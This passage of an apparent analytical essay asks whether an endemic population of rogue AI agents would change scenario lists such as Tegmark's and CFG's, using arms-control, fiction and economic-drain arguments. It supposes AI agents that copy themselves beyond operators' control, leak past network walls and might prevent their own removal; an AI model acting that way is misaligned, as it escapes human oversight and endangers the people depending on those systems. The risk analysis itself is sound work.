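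Adding every lasting condition would also make a classification unusable. Adding one yes-or-no question would double CFG's 512 combinations to 1,024, and adding five would raise them to 16,384. CFG left out job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. By the same reasoning, it could say that rogue agents mostly result from powerful open-weight models and weak safeguards, both of which it already asks about.

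But a condition can change which outcomes people are able to reach. In the 1880s a French company tried to build a canal through Panama, where yellow fever and malaria were endemic. Some 20,000 workers died, and the company went bankrupt. Poor engineering and finances also contributed to the failure. When the United States took over the project, it controlled the mosquitoes first, and it opened the canal in 1914. Endemic disease had made the canal much harder to build without ruling it out.

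An agreement to limit AI might be the equivalent project. In one of CFG's endings, the United States and China agree to pause some military AI work, and auditors inspect their data centres. Neither country trusts the other, and cyberattacks cause repeated crises. A population of rogue AIs would make such a truce harder to keep, because inspectors who found unexplained computing might not be able to tell whether a cheating government or rogue AIs were using it.

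Suppose each false alarm has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war. With one false alarm a year, the chance of war within 20 years is about 18 per cent. If rogue agents raised the number of false alarms to three a year, it would be about 45 per cent. The agents would be a background condition in both peace and war, but they would have more than doubled the chance of war. They could also help the agreement by giving both governments a reason to track chips.

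Endemic rogue AI might make some futures too dangerous to attempt. In Tegmark's egalitarian utopia, which he takes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, brain implants connect people to a system that watches what they see and hear, and can briefly switch off the muscles of someone about to commit a crime. People who had been unable for decades to keep rogue agents out of household devices such as televisions would have good reason to refuse the implants.

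Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* includes a roughly similar category, "decay", for structural failures that make extinction significantly more likely without one destructive war or a dramatic takeover. The paper covers only harm from human decisions about how to use AI, and explicitly excludes AI systems that act against their operators. Without that restriction, "decay" could include a rogue AI population that left society less able to deal with other dangers.

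The reply seems stronger than the defence, but it doesn't justify adding a thirteenth scenario to Tegmark's list or an eleventh ending to CFG's. It would make more sense to ask whether each existing scenario would still work with a few million uncontrolled agents online. Tegmark's surveillance state probably would, but CFG's truce might not, at least until inspectors could reliably recognise a rogue agent.

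### Walls and wildlife in fiction

Fiction writers have long treated rogue programs as something people live with. In the Cyberpunk games, which began with Mike Pondsmith's tabletop game in 1988, a hacker's self-spreading programs ruin the old global network. An organization that polices the network later builds a barrier, the Blackwall, and people retreat to smaller networks behind it, leaving the rest of the old network to rogue AIs. In the video game *Cyberpunk 2077* (2020), the barrier has lasted for decades, but it is itself an AI, and hackers sometimes get through it.

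This version assumes that separation keeps the situation stable. People don't try to reduce the population on the other side, so it can fill all the space it has, and a leak is always possible. The effect of a leak depends on how quickly defenders remove copies on their own side of the wall. If one agent gets through each month, and its descendants have a 65 per cent chance of dying out, as a single founder's did with the slower clean-up in the worked example, the chance that at least one family establishes itself within a year is above 99 per cent. If defenders remove copies faster than the agents can make them, every family dies out. A wall alone is therefore a poor defence, and this one also meant that people lost their worldwide network.

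Peter Watts, a novelist who trained as a marine biologist, imagined an internet full of "wildlife" in *Maelstrom* (2001). The wildlife consists of programs that have evolved from viruses and other code over a huge number of generations. People still use the network, although it is slow and unreliable. Some of the programs spread better when they carry the name of Lenie Clarke, a woman people are talking about, and they help turn her into a legend while she carries a deadly microbe across North America.

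Watts assumes that the population lasts but its members keep changing, which fits what is known about selection among copying programs, including the ones in Tierra. As a picture of the open internet, this is more believable than the Blackwall because the open internet has no natural border to defend. The Cyberpunk version may be a better guide to what a company or a country could do with its own network. Neither story is evidence about what will happen, but Watts's plot is a clear example of a background condition that makes a disaster more likely. The wildlife had been only a nuisance for years before it helped spread a disease, which nobody had designed it to do.

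### When a permanent drain would be existential

A constant drain mostly delays progress. The highest estimate of the loss from a million rogue agents was about 0.6 per cent of world output. If the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, people would reach any given level of wealth about 11 weeks later because of that loss. Ten million agents at the same cost each would delay them by about two years. Even if rogue agents halved the growth rate, progress would take roughly twice as long but wouldn't stop. Bostrom's maxipok rule for choosing between policies is to maximise the chance of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. By that rule, reaching a level of wealth late matters very little compared with never reaching it.

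To cause stagnation, the drain would have to grow faster than the economy for a long time. Suppose it started at $26 billion a year and grew by 15 per cent annually, as the documented cost of invasive species has, while output grew by 3 per cent. After about 62 years it would take a fifth of world output, and from then on its yearly increase would cancel out all economic growth. People would almost certainly do something drastic before that, because they tolerate neglected television boxes only while the problem is minor.

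The stagnation would also have to be permanent, a condition that is very hard to satisfy unless something keeps people from ever removing the agents. If people had even a 1 per cent chance each year of finding a way to remove them, the chance that the drain lasted a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. If the agents themselves could always prevent their removal, they would have taken control of at least that part of the future, and the outcome would no longer be merely chronic.

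People might also bring about the stagnation themselves. If rogue agents got into every powerful computer anyone built, governments might ban such computers for as long as the agents survived. Tegmark notes that critics could similarly accuse the Gatekeeper of holding back technology for ever and perhaps trapping humanity in the solar system. Nobody would have taken over, and people might live as comfortably as they do now. The outcome would count as endurable on Bostrom's grid, unless it were measured against the lives people could otherwise have had, but it would also be permanent stagnation, one of his four kinds of existential catastrophe.

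So a future could be existential in Bostrom's sense without involving extinction or takeover. Whether it was a catastrophe would depend on how much one values what humanity might have become, and many people would be content with a safe world at roughly today's level of technology. People living in it also couldn't know that it was permanent, because the ban could end as soon as somebody designed a powerful computer that the agents couldn't get into.
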